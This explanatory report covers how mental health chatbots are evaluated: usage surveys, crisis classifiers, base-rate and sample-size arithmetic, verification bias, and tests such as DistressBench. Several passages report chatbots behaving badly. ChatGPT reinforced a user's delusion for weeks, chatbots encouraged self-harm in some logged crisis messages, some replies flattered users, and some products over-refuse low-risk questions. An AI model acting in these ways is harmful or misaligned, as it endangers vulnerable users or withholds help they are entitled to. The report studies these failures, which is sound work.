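# Evaluating mental health chatbots: rare crisis conversations, access to real chat data, and what the metrics measure

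## What is being evaluated, and what counts as safe or helpful

A mental health chatbot is a program that talks with people about distress, symptoms or ways of coping. Some people use a general-purpose chatbot for this, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Others use a purpose-built chatbot, such as Ash or Wysa, designed and marketed for mental health support. Researchers, companies and consumer groups have tried to find out whether these conversations are safe and helpful, but they have often measured different things under the same names.

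Current chatbots are harder to test than older ones, which followed a decision tree, so a tester could check every possible reply for danger. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, composes a new reply each time, and nobody can read all the possible replies in advance. In *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks*, Flathers, Dwyer and colleagues give the example of Tessa, a rule-based chatbot for people with eating disorders. After an upgrade to generative AI, allegedly without the knowledge of the researchers behind it, Tessa gave users diet content.

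The two kinds of product differ more clearly in their marketing than in what their makers will vouch for. Anthropic writes in its suicide risk protocol that Claude "is not designed as a therapist". The maker of Ash advertises "AI built for therapy" but states in its terms and conditions that the tool is not a healthcare provider (Healthcare Brew, 2025). Some cases fall in between. On Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, users had held more than 205 million conversations with one called "Psychologist" by the time Flathers and colleagues wrote.

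### How many people use them

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in late February and early March. Sixteen percent had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health, including 28% of those aged 18 to 29. Much of this use was looking things up. Nine percent of adults had talked through personal concerns with a chatbot as they might with a companion. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI for mental health (30% versus 14%).

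RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that use among 12- to 21-year-olds in the US rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year, and that 63% of those users had told nobody about it. In a late-2025 survey for the charity Mental Health UK, 37% of UK adults said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Two thirds of those people had used a general-purpose assistant rather than a mental health app, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026).

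Other surveys give far lower numbers. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of 24,132 students in England surveyed in early 2025 had used a chatbot for mental health support. Country and date may explain some of the gap with RAND's figure, but the wording probably explains some too. RAND asked about advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which includes many everyday difficulties, while the English students picked from a list of sources of mental health support. Dolan also cites a review that found published estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users. Calculating a rate of harm per user therefore requires first defining who counts as a user.

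### The layers of a deployed chatbot

A person who types into ChatGPT or Claude is dealing with several pieces of software at once, and occasionally with people.

The model writes the replies. Its maker shapes it through training and through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. A risk classifier, a smaller model that runs alongside it, scans the conversation for signs of danger. On Claude.ai, Anthropic uses a classifier to trigger a banner with helplines for the user's country. Anthropic's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* attributes the banner to a detection system separate from the model that writes the replies. Users can dismiss the banner, which then stays hidden for about two hours. By contrast, *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a panel in Google's Gemini that keeps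 the option of reaching professional help visible for the rest of the conversation.

OpenAI also uses classifiers to block replies that go against its models' safety training. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company admitted that these classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is, and that the model's safety training can degrade over very long conversations. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a further safeguard that can route a conversation to a reasoning model, which spends longer on each answer, when the system detects signs of acute distress. This applies whichever model the user had picked. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to carry short notes about earlier warning signs from one chat into another (OpenAI, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*,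 2026).

Safety features can also bring in human help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, trained reviewers look at the case, and if they agree, the contact gets a brief notice with no transcript. The number of people this protects is unknown. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the feature was missing from voice mode and that a new user never saw it mentioned during sign-up. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

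Some purpose-built products involve people much more directly in the conversation. At Sonar, a school service reviewed in Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, the AI only suggests replies and flags concerns, and a human coach sends every message the student receives.

Many outside tests evaluate only the model, without the consumer app around it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a typical example, ran 810 conversations between nine models and simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person in distress. It used OpenRouter, a service that passes messages to many companies' APIs, the interfaces that let developers' programs use a model directly. Such a test cannot show whether the banner on Claude.ai would have appeared or whether ChatGPT would have switched models. Company tests can be just as narrow. Anthropic ran its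 published suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies.

Ash shows how much this matters, as the only product here with published figures for two layers side by side. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations; four of its six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. Clinicians confirmed that the risk classifier had missed at least 80 conversations about suicide or self-injury. The model had still given crisis resources in 77 of those 80, so both layers together missed 3.

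Layers can also fail together when one depends on another. Common Sense Media's testers disclosed suicidal thoughts to Alongside, a school chatbot that alerts counsellors, and the software labelled at least one disclosure "Risk Level: None". The human layer depended on that detector, so a counsellor who relied on the dashboard might never have looked at the disclosure.

A good score for a model does not transfer to every product built on it. Flathers and colleagues note that the same base model can behave very differently in different tools. They add that one firm may supply the model, another the fine-tuning and a third the instructions, each assuming that another has handled safety. Model updates can also make earlier test results outdated.

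### Harm, crisis response and benefit

"Safe" and "helpful" cover at least three questions: whether the chatbot avoids doing harm, whether it responds well in a crisis, and whether the person using it gets better. A chatbot can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Avoiding harm means not supplying dangerous information, reinforcing a delusion, or encouraging someone to hurt themselves. A program could meet this standard by refusing to discuss anything. Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to Ash and to six general-purpose models. On the questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, Ash gave a direct answer about 5% of the time, while three models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series always did. We can't tell from these percentages alone whether Ash is safer or just less useful. Anthropic addresses part of the problem by also counting how often Claude refuses harmless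 requests.

A crisis conversation is one in which the user shows signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm or another acute mental health emergency. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or intent. Someone who tells a friend "some nights I think about ending it" is describing suicidal ideation, even if they have no plan. Non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI) means deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die.

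To respond well to either, a chatbot has to notice the signs, judge how serious they are, and point the person towards help without driving them away. Refusing dangerous requests is not enough. Experts do not fully agree on what a good response looks like. Peart and colleagues report that when Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies, agreement was poor because the psychiatrists differed over whether safety, keeping the person engaged or cultural context should come first.

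Evaluators can learn whether a person gets better only by looking at their life after the chat, not from the chatbot's politeness, a correct phone number or user ratings. In RAND's survey, 92% of young users called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers warned that this might reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. Among the English students who had used a chatbot for support, 63% still wanted more help than they had received. Common Sense Media says its tests did not cover long-term outcomes or whether teenagers act on a suggestion to seek professional care.

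One of the three Ash failures shows that a response can fail a safety check and still seem to help the user. A user talked about self-harm, and the model de-escalated but gave no crisis line. Stamatis and colleagues correctly counted this as a failure under their protocol. The user, who had received crisis resources a week before and received them again three days later, left feedback that the urge had gone away. This is weak evidence of benefit, since it records how one person felt shortly afterwards.

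### Terms for measuring performance

A risk classifier works much like a smoke alarm. Suppose that over some years a house has 10 real fires and 1,000 evenings of ordinary cooking. The alarm sounds for 9 of the fires, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, is 90%. The fire it missed is a false negative. It stays silent on 950 of the cooking evenings, so its specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly leaves alone, is 95%. But it sounds on the other 50, so only 9 of its 59 alarms are for fires. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, is about 15%. This value is low because of the base rate, which is how common the event is. The house has only one fire for every 100 evenings of cooking.

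In a random sample of 600 Ash conversations, clinicians found 6 with suicidal ideation or nonsuicidal self-injury (NSSI). An automated judge flagged all 6, along with 5 of the other 594, so its sensitivity was 100%, its specificity 99.2%, and its positive predictive value 55%. With only 6 true cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 54%.

That judge was an LLM judge, a language model that scores replies or conversations in place of a human rater. Human and machine raters usually work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Inter-rater agreement is how often two raters give the same reply or conversation the same verdict. Researchers report it as a percentage or as kappa, a statistic that adjusts for the agreement expected by chance.

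A process metric scores what the chatbot said or did, usually whether its reply gave a crisis line or another recommended response. An outcome measure records what happened to the person using the chatbot, and a typical one is the change in their score on a depression questionnaire.

### What stands in the way

The conversations that matter most are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users have chats containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has so many users that this is a great many people, but a researcher who reads a few hundred ordinary chats may not come across one such conversation.

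Companies also hold the production traffic, the real conversations people have with a released product, and much of it is intensely private. In *Evaluating Use of Large Language Models for Therapy*, a set of slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, Agnew and Ong complained that the public does not know how many people use these models for therapy, how often that use turns harmful, or what companies do to protect them. They also said that the field does not yet have an effective method for evaluating general-purpose models used for therapy.

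What is easy to score may not be what matters. A program can quickly check whether a reply contained a hotline number, but finding out whether anyone called it, and whether that person was better off months later, takes consent, time and money. Privacy rules also make it hard to connect a referral with what followed. Anthropic, for example, sends helplines nothing about a user's conversations, which is surely what most users would want.

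Researchers have tried several approaches to these obstacles. Statistical reasoning shows how many conversations an evaluator would have to examine to estimate a failure rate reliably. Testers send models single written prompts, scripted exchanges or simulated users, and score the responses. Companies run classifiers and judges over live conversations and publish some of the totals. Outsiders work with transcripts that users share, interviews and whatever the companies release. Clinical trials give some people a chatbot and others a comparison, then measure symptoms in both groups weeks later.

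## Why rare conversations are hard to measure

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.03% contained signs of emotional attachment. Some people fall into more than one category, so the percentages can't be added to get a total.

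OpenAI called this an initial analysis and gave no margins of error. It warned that the estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods developed, and that small measurement differences have large effects when events are this rare. There seems to be no newer estimate for ChatGPT as a whole. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a Michigan Public story produced by NPR, still used the 0.15% figure in August 2026. Applied to the 900 million weekly users cited for ChatGPT, that comes to more than 1.35 million people a week. Anthropic gave no such figure for Claude when it described its suicide and self-harm safeguards in December 2025.

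### Users, conversations and messages

OpenAI's suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing one by the other therefore does not show how many messages a person in crisis sends.

The psychosis and mania figures use the same definition, so they differ only because one counts users and the other counts messages. If 10,000 users each sent 100 messages in a week, OpenAI's rates would mean that 7 users and 100 of the million messages showed signs of psychosis or mania, or about 14 messages for each of the 7. A single message is enough to count a user, but that person's other messages, about recipes or homework, lower the message rate. The message rate also depends on how much everyone else uses ChatGPT. If programmers doubled their use, the share of messages showing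 distress would fall even though nobody was less distressed. A rate per conversation would normally fall between the other two, but OpenAI did not publish one.

The share of users in crisis also depends on the time window. In a fixed group of users, a weekly share of 0.15% would also be 0.15% a year if the same people were in crisis every week, but 52 times as large, or 7.8%, if different people were in crisis each week. The actual yearly share must be between these two figures, and we can't narrow the range from a weekly figure alone.

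The definition used can change the measured rate even more. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a language-model classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Under a conservative definition, which required an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, 0.21% of conversations were about mental health. Under an expansive definition, which accepted even peripheral mental health content, 4.90% were, 23 times as many. Neither figure is a rate of crisis conversations, and the researchers recommend that future studies report those conversations separately from requests for clinical help and from general emotional talk.

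The confidence intervals are very narrow (0.20% to 0.22% for the conservative definition), but they account only for sampling error. The classifier's mistakes probably matter more. Its specificity was 95% when checked against human ratings. If that held across the whole collection, the classifier would have wrongly flagged about 31,000 conversations, roughly as many as the expansive definition counted in total.

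Estimates also differ when the categories are broader. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an analysis in which 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another in which roughly 6% of Claude conversations in March and April 2026 involved personal guidance. Someone asking whether to change jobs could count towards the second figure. We can infer little from either figure about how many people are in danger.

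### Why most alarms are false

Nobody can read every message, so a company relies on a detector. At OpenAI's rate of 0.05%, 500 in a million messages show signs of suicidal ideation or intent. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.5%, which would be very good for a task like this, would find 475 of them. It would also wrongly flag 0.5% of the other 999,500 messages, or about 5,000, so fewer than 9% of its flags would be correct.

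The general formula, with b for the base rate, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless specificity is extremely close to 100%. For half of the flags in this example to be real, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.95%, or one false alarm per 2,100 ordinary messages.

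Most detectors give each message a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a message is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical. Each row describes the same million messages.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True cases found | True cases missed | False alarms | Flags that are real |
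|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 99.95% | 350 | 150 | 500 | 41% |
| Middle | 95% | 99.5% | 475 | 25 | 5,000 | 9% |
| Loose | 99% | 98% | 495 | 5 | 20,000 | 2% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one finds messages from 20 more people but adds 15,000 false alarms, or 750 for each extra case. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a flag triggers. A helpline banner takes a moment of the user's attention, so a company can reasonably show it too often. Anthropic's classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal ideation. This is reasonable for a banner, but it would make a count of banners useless for estimating how many users are at risk.

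Human review takes much more time. At two minutes per flagged message, reviewers would need about 28 hours per million messages at the strict threshold, about 180 hours at the middle one, and nearly 700 at the loose one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. OpenAI aims to review possible Trusted Contact notifications in under an hour, which is feasible only if the system sends reviewers few enough cases. A false alarm at this stage could also lead OpenAI to wrongly tell a user's mother or friend that the user may be suicidal.

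OpenAI acknowledged the trade-off in a footnote to its October 2025 estimates, writing that to get useful recall (sensitivity) "we have to tolerate some false positives". It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. OpenAI did not give the precision (positive predictive value) or recall of its detectors in the post.

Those missing numbers affect the prevalence estimates too. In the middle row of the table, the detector flags about 0.55% of messages, 11 times the true rate of 0.05%. An analyst can correct for this with a standard formula:

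true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity is enough to ruin the estimate. The formula returns 0.05% with the correct specificity, 99.5%, but if the analyst assumes 99.6%, it returns 0.16%, about three times the correct figure. With 99.4%, it returns an impossible negative number. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 19,000 correctly labelled ordinary messages. OpenAI may well have used a better method, such as having people check what the detector flagged. But its post does not explain how it got from flags to prevalence, so outsiders cannot tell how large the error might be.

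### How many conversations are enough

An evaluator wants to know both how often crises occur and how often the chatbot handles them badly. A run of good results is weaker evidence than it looks.

Suppose the chatbot fails in a share p of crisis conversations, and the evaluator examines n of them, picked independently. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, the evaluator asks which failure rate would make a clean record only 5% likely:

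(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a chatbot handles 30 crisis conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

To put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, the evaluator needs about 300 crisis conversations with no failures. If 0.15% of weekly users have such a conversation, finding 300 such users means sampling about 200,000 users at random and going through everything they wrote that week. With one failure, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would need about 470 conversations, from more than 300,000 users.

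Even this assumes that the conversations are independent. Three hundred conversations from 30 people carry less information than 300 from different people, because a chatbot that misunderstands someone once is likely to misunderstand them again. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of chat logs from people whom chatbots had harmed, shows how few crisis messages even long logs may contain. The researchers verified 69 messages in which participants expressed suicidal or self-harm thoughts. The chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of such cases. If the 69 messages were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 19%. The real uncertainty is greater because the messages came from a small group of people, and the rate does not apply to ordinary users because the participants were chosen for having been harmed.

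A 1% bound on the failure rate is not strict for a product of this size. If ChatGPT had a billion weekly users and 0.15% of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be 1.5 million people a week, and a 1% failure rate would mean 15,000 of them got a bad response. Some of these failures would be minor, such as a reply that left out a helpline, and many of the people would come to no harm, but other failures might be very serious. A failure rate of 0.1% would still affect 1,500 people a week. To establish by random sampling that the rate was no higher than that, an evaluator would need 3,000 crisis conversations without a failure, drawn from about 2 million users.

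Software failures also tend to occur together because a flaw in a model update reaches every user at once, whereas a counsellor's bad habit affects only their own clients. The evaluator's 300 clean conversations are evidence only about the version that produced them, so a new version requires a new sample.

Evaluators can write crisis conversations instead of waiting for real ones, which can give them a thousand cases without using anyone's private chats. OpenAI does this before releasing a model. It picks cases that are likely to go wrong, and cautions that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The rule of three still gives an upper bound on the failure rate for written cases, but only for the kinds of cases the test's designers thought of.

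The other shortcut is to review only the messages that the detector flags. In the worked example, a reviewer would have to read about 600,000 random messages to find 300 true cases, but only about 3,500 flagged ones. Almost any company would choose the shorter review, but the reviewer would not see the cases that the detector missed.

### The misses that reviewers never see

Reviewers who read only flagged messages can calculate the detector's positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are real cases. For example, 475 real cases among some 5,500 flags gives a value of about 9%. The reviewers cannot calculate the detector's sensitivity, because that also depends on how many real cases it missed.

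On a second hypothetical platform, 950 messages in a million show signs of suicidal ideation, and the detector finds only half of them. Its reviewers also see 475 real cases and about 5,000 false alarms, so they can't tell from the flagged messages whether the detector finds 50% of cases or 95%. This problem is called verification bias. When reviewers check only flagged messages, the data contain no record of the cases the detector missed, and an evaluator who treats the unflagged messages as safe will conclude that it missed none.

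In OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, human reviewers see only what automated monitoring has flagged. They can stop a false alarm but cannot catch a case the monitoring missed. This is a sensible way to run an alert system, but the reviewers' verdicts don't measure how well the whole system finds people at risk.

Reading a random sample of unflagged messages as well can fix this, but it is slow. In the original example, 25 missed cases lie among 994,500 unflagged messages, or about one in 40,000. If a reviewer reads 10,000 of them and finds nothing, the rule of three implies that up to 3 in 10,000 could still be misses, or about 300 messages in all. The detector's true sensitivity could then be as low as 61%. A company could get a better estimate by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and weighting the results accordingly. Misses among the messages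 that the detector scored as completely harmless would still be hard to find.

Verification bias can also distort the chatbot's own failure rate. The cases that a detector misses are probably less obvious, and the chatbot may struggle with them too. If the chatbot fails in 1% of the 475 flagged cases and 20% of the 25 missed ones, its overall failure rate is about 2%, twice what the reviewers would report. But the chatbot does not always fail where the detector does. Stamatis and colleagues found that on Ash, the model gave crisis resources in nearly all of the conversations that the classifier had missed.

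Outsiders can find a system's misses by writing test conversations themselves, because they know what they typed and can tell when an alert should have followed. In October 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, reported such a test of the alerts that OpenAI offers to parents. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and received no alerts.

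If the accounts were independent, twelve in a row without an alert would put the miss rate above 78% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning that gives the rule of three. But they may not have been independent, because a single setup delay could have prevented alerts on many accounts at once. According to *凤凰网's OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Reuters, OpenAI replied that linking two accounts and activating the alerts can take several hours, and that most of the tests had probably ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had received a prompt alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had led to a notification.

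Each side may be partly right. A new account that discusses suicide within an hour is unusual, and a system tuned to real teenagers might treat it differently. But a parent who becomes worried and links accounts that night would have the same kind of account as the testers. Planted cases show that misses happen under particular conditions. Nobody knows how closely the testers' accounts resemble those of teenagers in trouble, so these tests can't measure what share of real crises the system misses.

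### What a larger sample cannot fix

All of these calculations assume that a reader can correctly judge whether a conversation is a crisis and whether the chatbot failed. More data reduces random error, but it doesn't correct wrong labels or fill in missing information.

People often do not state what they mean. Anthropic says that users' intentions are "often genuinely ambiguous", so its tests include fiction, research questions and indirect expressions of distress. Someone may use slang or a private code, or ask a practical question whose meaning depends on something they said the week before. A detector trained on explicit statements will miss many of these messages, and a human reviewer may too. If both miss the same messages, even a careful audit of unflagged messages will not find them.

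Explicit statements need interpretation too. In their audit, Stamatis and colleagues describe thoughts like "I wish I were dead" as common in therapy and flag them as an active crisis only when planning or preparation accompanies them. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot might reasonably flag every such sentence, and would then report a very different crisis rate from the same conversations.

What users write may also be a poor guide to their risk. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues point out that two users can write similar things while in very different states of mind. They add that in psychiatric practice, the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least. If so, a sample of messages that mention suicide, however large, will leave out some of the people at highest risk.

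#### Risk that builds over weeks

Morrin and colleagues' main argument is that harm can build up over time. They write that clinicians are seeing a minority of users drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. A person may sleep less, withdraw from other people and focus increasingly on the chatbot without receiving any single reply that a reviewer would call unsafe. Multi-turn tests often stop at five turns, while harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges. A reviewer might sample 300 messages at random from such a spiral and find nothing wrong with any of them.

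Sometimes individual messages do contain warning signs. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged a man named Allan Brooks in the belief that the world's fate was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the transcripts, which total more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reported that the tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This does not establish that OpenAI had the same flags at the time. The flags do suggest that better detection of single messages would not have been enough, and that a person or system also needed to notice them accumulating in one user's account.

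OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026 that warning signs can be "subtle, spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations", and that a request may look harmless until one reads it alongside an earlier chat. ChatGPT now carries notes between chats, which are meant to help it recognize such cases. In the company's internal tests of risk spread over several conversations, the default model's rate of safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. An evaluator who reads one chat at a time doesn't see the earlier chats either, and will misjudge some of the same cases.

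Morrin and colleagues propose evaluating the whole dialogue as one unit, and recording when risk first appears, how it grows and how long any safety response lasts. They suggest borrowing methods from therapy research, such as estimating how many turns usually pass before the first high-risk sign. This would let evaluators answer better questions, but the same number of messages would yield fewer cases, because a month of one person's messages becomes a single case. An evaluator who previously needed 300 short conversations would have to follow 300 people for a month. Reviewers would also have to read far more about each person's private life.

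#### Experts who disagree

OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health situations were desirable, and the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If each case has a right answer and two clinicians make mistakes independently and equally often, 75% agreement means that each is wrong about 15% of the time. Raters with that error rate cannot establish that a chatbot fails in fewer than 1% of cases, even if they read a million conversations. The 15% estimate is a little high for conversations in general, because OpenAI chose difficult ones and clinicians should agree more often on routine ones. Having several raters judge each conversation would also help, but only where they disagree because of mistakes rather than different views of good care.

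Views differ on whether a chatbot should end a conversation when a user mentions suicide. Many rubrics would pass a chatbot that stops abruptly, because it has said nothing dangerous. Morrin and colleagues compare this to a psychotherapist who gets up and leaves the room. They cite research on crisis lines in which unplanned disconnections can interrupt efforts to calm someone down, but acknowledge that this does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. Until clinicians settle the question, the same reply may count as a success in one study and a failure in another.

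Raters also disagree about which conversations to count. In McBain and colleagues' study, two reviewers labelled 370 conversations as related to mental health or not, and agreed on 94%. But most of the conversations were obviously about something else, and the reported kappa of 0.65 implies that the reviewers would have agreed on about 83% by chance. They disagreed about 22 conversations, which is more than half the number finally confirmed as mental health conversations (the published accuracy figures imply about 39).

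#### What happens after the chat ends

The data usually don't show what happened to the user, which is the outcome that matters most. When a user stops writing, the log looks the same whether they died, felt better, or switched to another chatbot.

Sophie Rottenberg died at 29. According to NPR, she had told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. A news report reposted by the AI Incident Database says that a friend visiting her parents looked through her laptop and found that she had used ChatGPT as a therapist for five months. Her mother knew that she had been unwell but had "no inkling" that she was still having suicidal thoughts. Without the friend's search, her death might never have been linked to those conversations.

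A company therefore cannot calculate from its logs how often a crisis conversation precedes an attempt or a death, or whether a reply that its rubric scored as excellent made any difference. Reports from families don't provide a rate either, because nobody knows how many similar users recovered or how many deaths were never connected to a chatbot. Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to collect reports of suspected cases, invite patients to donate their transcripts, and link these with consent to hospital admissions and self-harm events in health records. They call the method unremarkable, and medicine does follow up other exposures this way. It would depend on people letting researchers see both their chats and their medical records.

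## Tests with written prompts and simulated users

Most published comparisons of how chatbots handle a crisis use invented conversations, because real ones are rare and private. Invented conversations also let testers give every model the same cases.

Testers decide which cases to include, how a person in distress talks and what a good reply contains. The simplest tests use single questions, while more elaborate ones use whole conversations, often with one model playing the user and another grading the result. Whole conversations are closer to real use, but someone has to check the extra models too.

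### Single prompts

In 2025 McBain, Cantor and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, at five levels of risk. They asked each chatbot each question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies. According to HealthDay's *chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*, ChatGPT and Claude answered the very low-risk questions directly every time, and none of the three chatbots directly answered any very high-risk question. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish the levels in between. Claude was more likely than ChatGPT to answer directly, and Gemini was much less likely than either.

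This kind of test can show whether a model gives out dangerous information. It shows little about support, because a flat refusal and a kind reply with a crisis line both count as "no direct answer". For the middle levels, it isn't obvious which response is right.

Stamatis and colleagues later reran four published tests on Ash and six general-purpose models. One test used prompts about suicide, eating disorders and substance use from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. On these prompts, 6.2% of Ash's replies were potentially harmful, compared with 18.0% to 52.0% for the other models. As with the suicide questions, Ash may have done better partly because it said less.

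SimpleSafetyTests (Vidgen et al., 2023) is cruder. It has 100 prompts that a safe model should not comply with, covering five kinds of harm, including a category for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Some models already passed every prompt when the test came out, so it is what researchers call saturated. It can still identify a very unsafe model, but it can't rank the good ones.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026), published in *JMIR Mental Health*, is a much larger single-prompt test. The team worked with psychologists and people with lived experience to define six kinds of crisis: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, misuse of or withdrawal from drugs or alcohol, and dangerous risk-taking. They drew 2,046 test messages from 12 public datasets and had five models answer each one three times. An LLM judge rated the replies from 1 (harmful)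 to 5 (fully appropriate).

GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 very rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often. GPT-5 nano is a small model and DeepSeek-V3.2 is open-weight, so neither model size nor whether the weights are public seems to explain the difference. All five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly and relied on stock phrases.

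That last finding calls for some caution because GPT-4o mini had sorted the test messages into the six categories, and the judge saw the category along with the message. If GPT-4o mini misread an indirect message, the judge scored the replies against the wrong standard. The test is therefore least reliable for indirect messages, which the models handled worst.

### DistressBench

In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tried to score both what a good reply contains and what it leaves out. Their test, released that October, has 718 English conversations in 23 categories, from suicide planning and psychosis to grief and uncontrolled anger. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. The user writes once in 299 conversations and three times in nearly all of the other 419. The model under test writes every reply, but its replies don't change the user's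 messages, and the judges score only the last reply.

Each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 criteria, and each criterion has a weight from 1 to 20. The criteria cover seven dimensions:

- recognising the distress
- compassion
- de-escalation, meaning practical steps to reduce the distress
- crisis lines and other resources
- disclaimers, such as saying that the chatbot is not a clinician
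- not moralising
- not saying anything harmful

A language model drafted most of the rubrics from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of its criteria and added 1,731 of their own.

The score for a conversation is:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Suppose a user writes that everyone would be better off without them. The rubric and verdicts below are invented.

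| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises possible suicidal thoughts | 15 | Yes |
| Responds warmly without agreeing that things are hopeless | 10 | Yes |
| Offers a way to get through the next hour | 12 | No |
| Gives the number of the 988 crisis line | 18 | Yes |
| Suggests someone to be with tonight | 12 | No |
| Says nothing harmful | 8 | Yes |
| Says that it is not a clinician | 5 | No |

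The reply earns 15 + 10 + 18 + 8 = 51 of the 80 available points, or 64%. Partly meeting a criterion earns no points. A model's overall score is its average over all 718 conversations, each run three times.

Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro) vote on every criterion, and the majority decides. Rein and colleagues chose this panel from 455 possible ones by comparing their verdicts with those of three clinicians on 75 of the conversations. The panel's average kappa with a clinician was 0.732, while the clinicians' average kappa with each other was 0.640. A majority vote evens out the occasional odd verdict, and each clinician was voting alone, so the panel's higher kappa doesn't mean that it knows more than the clinicians.

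#### What the models did

The best of 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The median was 71.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%. Reference replies from the clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the rubric when they wrote them. Nobody has measured how counsellors would score under the same conditions as the models.

The median model met 94.5% of the criteria on avoiding harmful content and 98.2% of those on not moralising. It met 70.3% of the criteria on resources and only 46.0% of those on de-escalation. Most of these models would have scored almost equally well on a test that covered only dangerous content.

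The median for disclaimers was even lower, at 8.3%, but this matters less because the instructions for drafting the rubrics called for a disclaimer criterion every time, whether or not a clinician would have thought of one. Leaving these criteria out raises the models' scores by up to 4 percentage points and doesn't change their ranking.

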